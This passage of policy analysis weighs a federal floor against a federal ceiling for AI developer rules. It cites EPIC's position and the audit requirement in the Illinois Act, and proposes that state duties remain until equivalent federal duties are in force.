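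Butler, speaking for EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies less certainty than a federal ceiling, because they would sometimes have to wait for a court to rule. But a mistake in a ceiling would be harder to correct, because states could not set stricter rules. If the federal rules did not cover a new danger, no state could act until Congress did.

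The Illinois Act gives way only to a federal standard that also requires audits, which suggests a workable compromise. Congress could let each state duty stand until an equivalent federal duty is operating. Developers would eventually have one set of rules, and Illinois would keep its audits until federal audits began.
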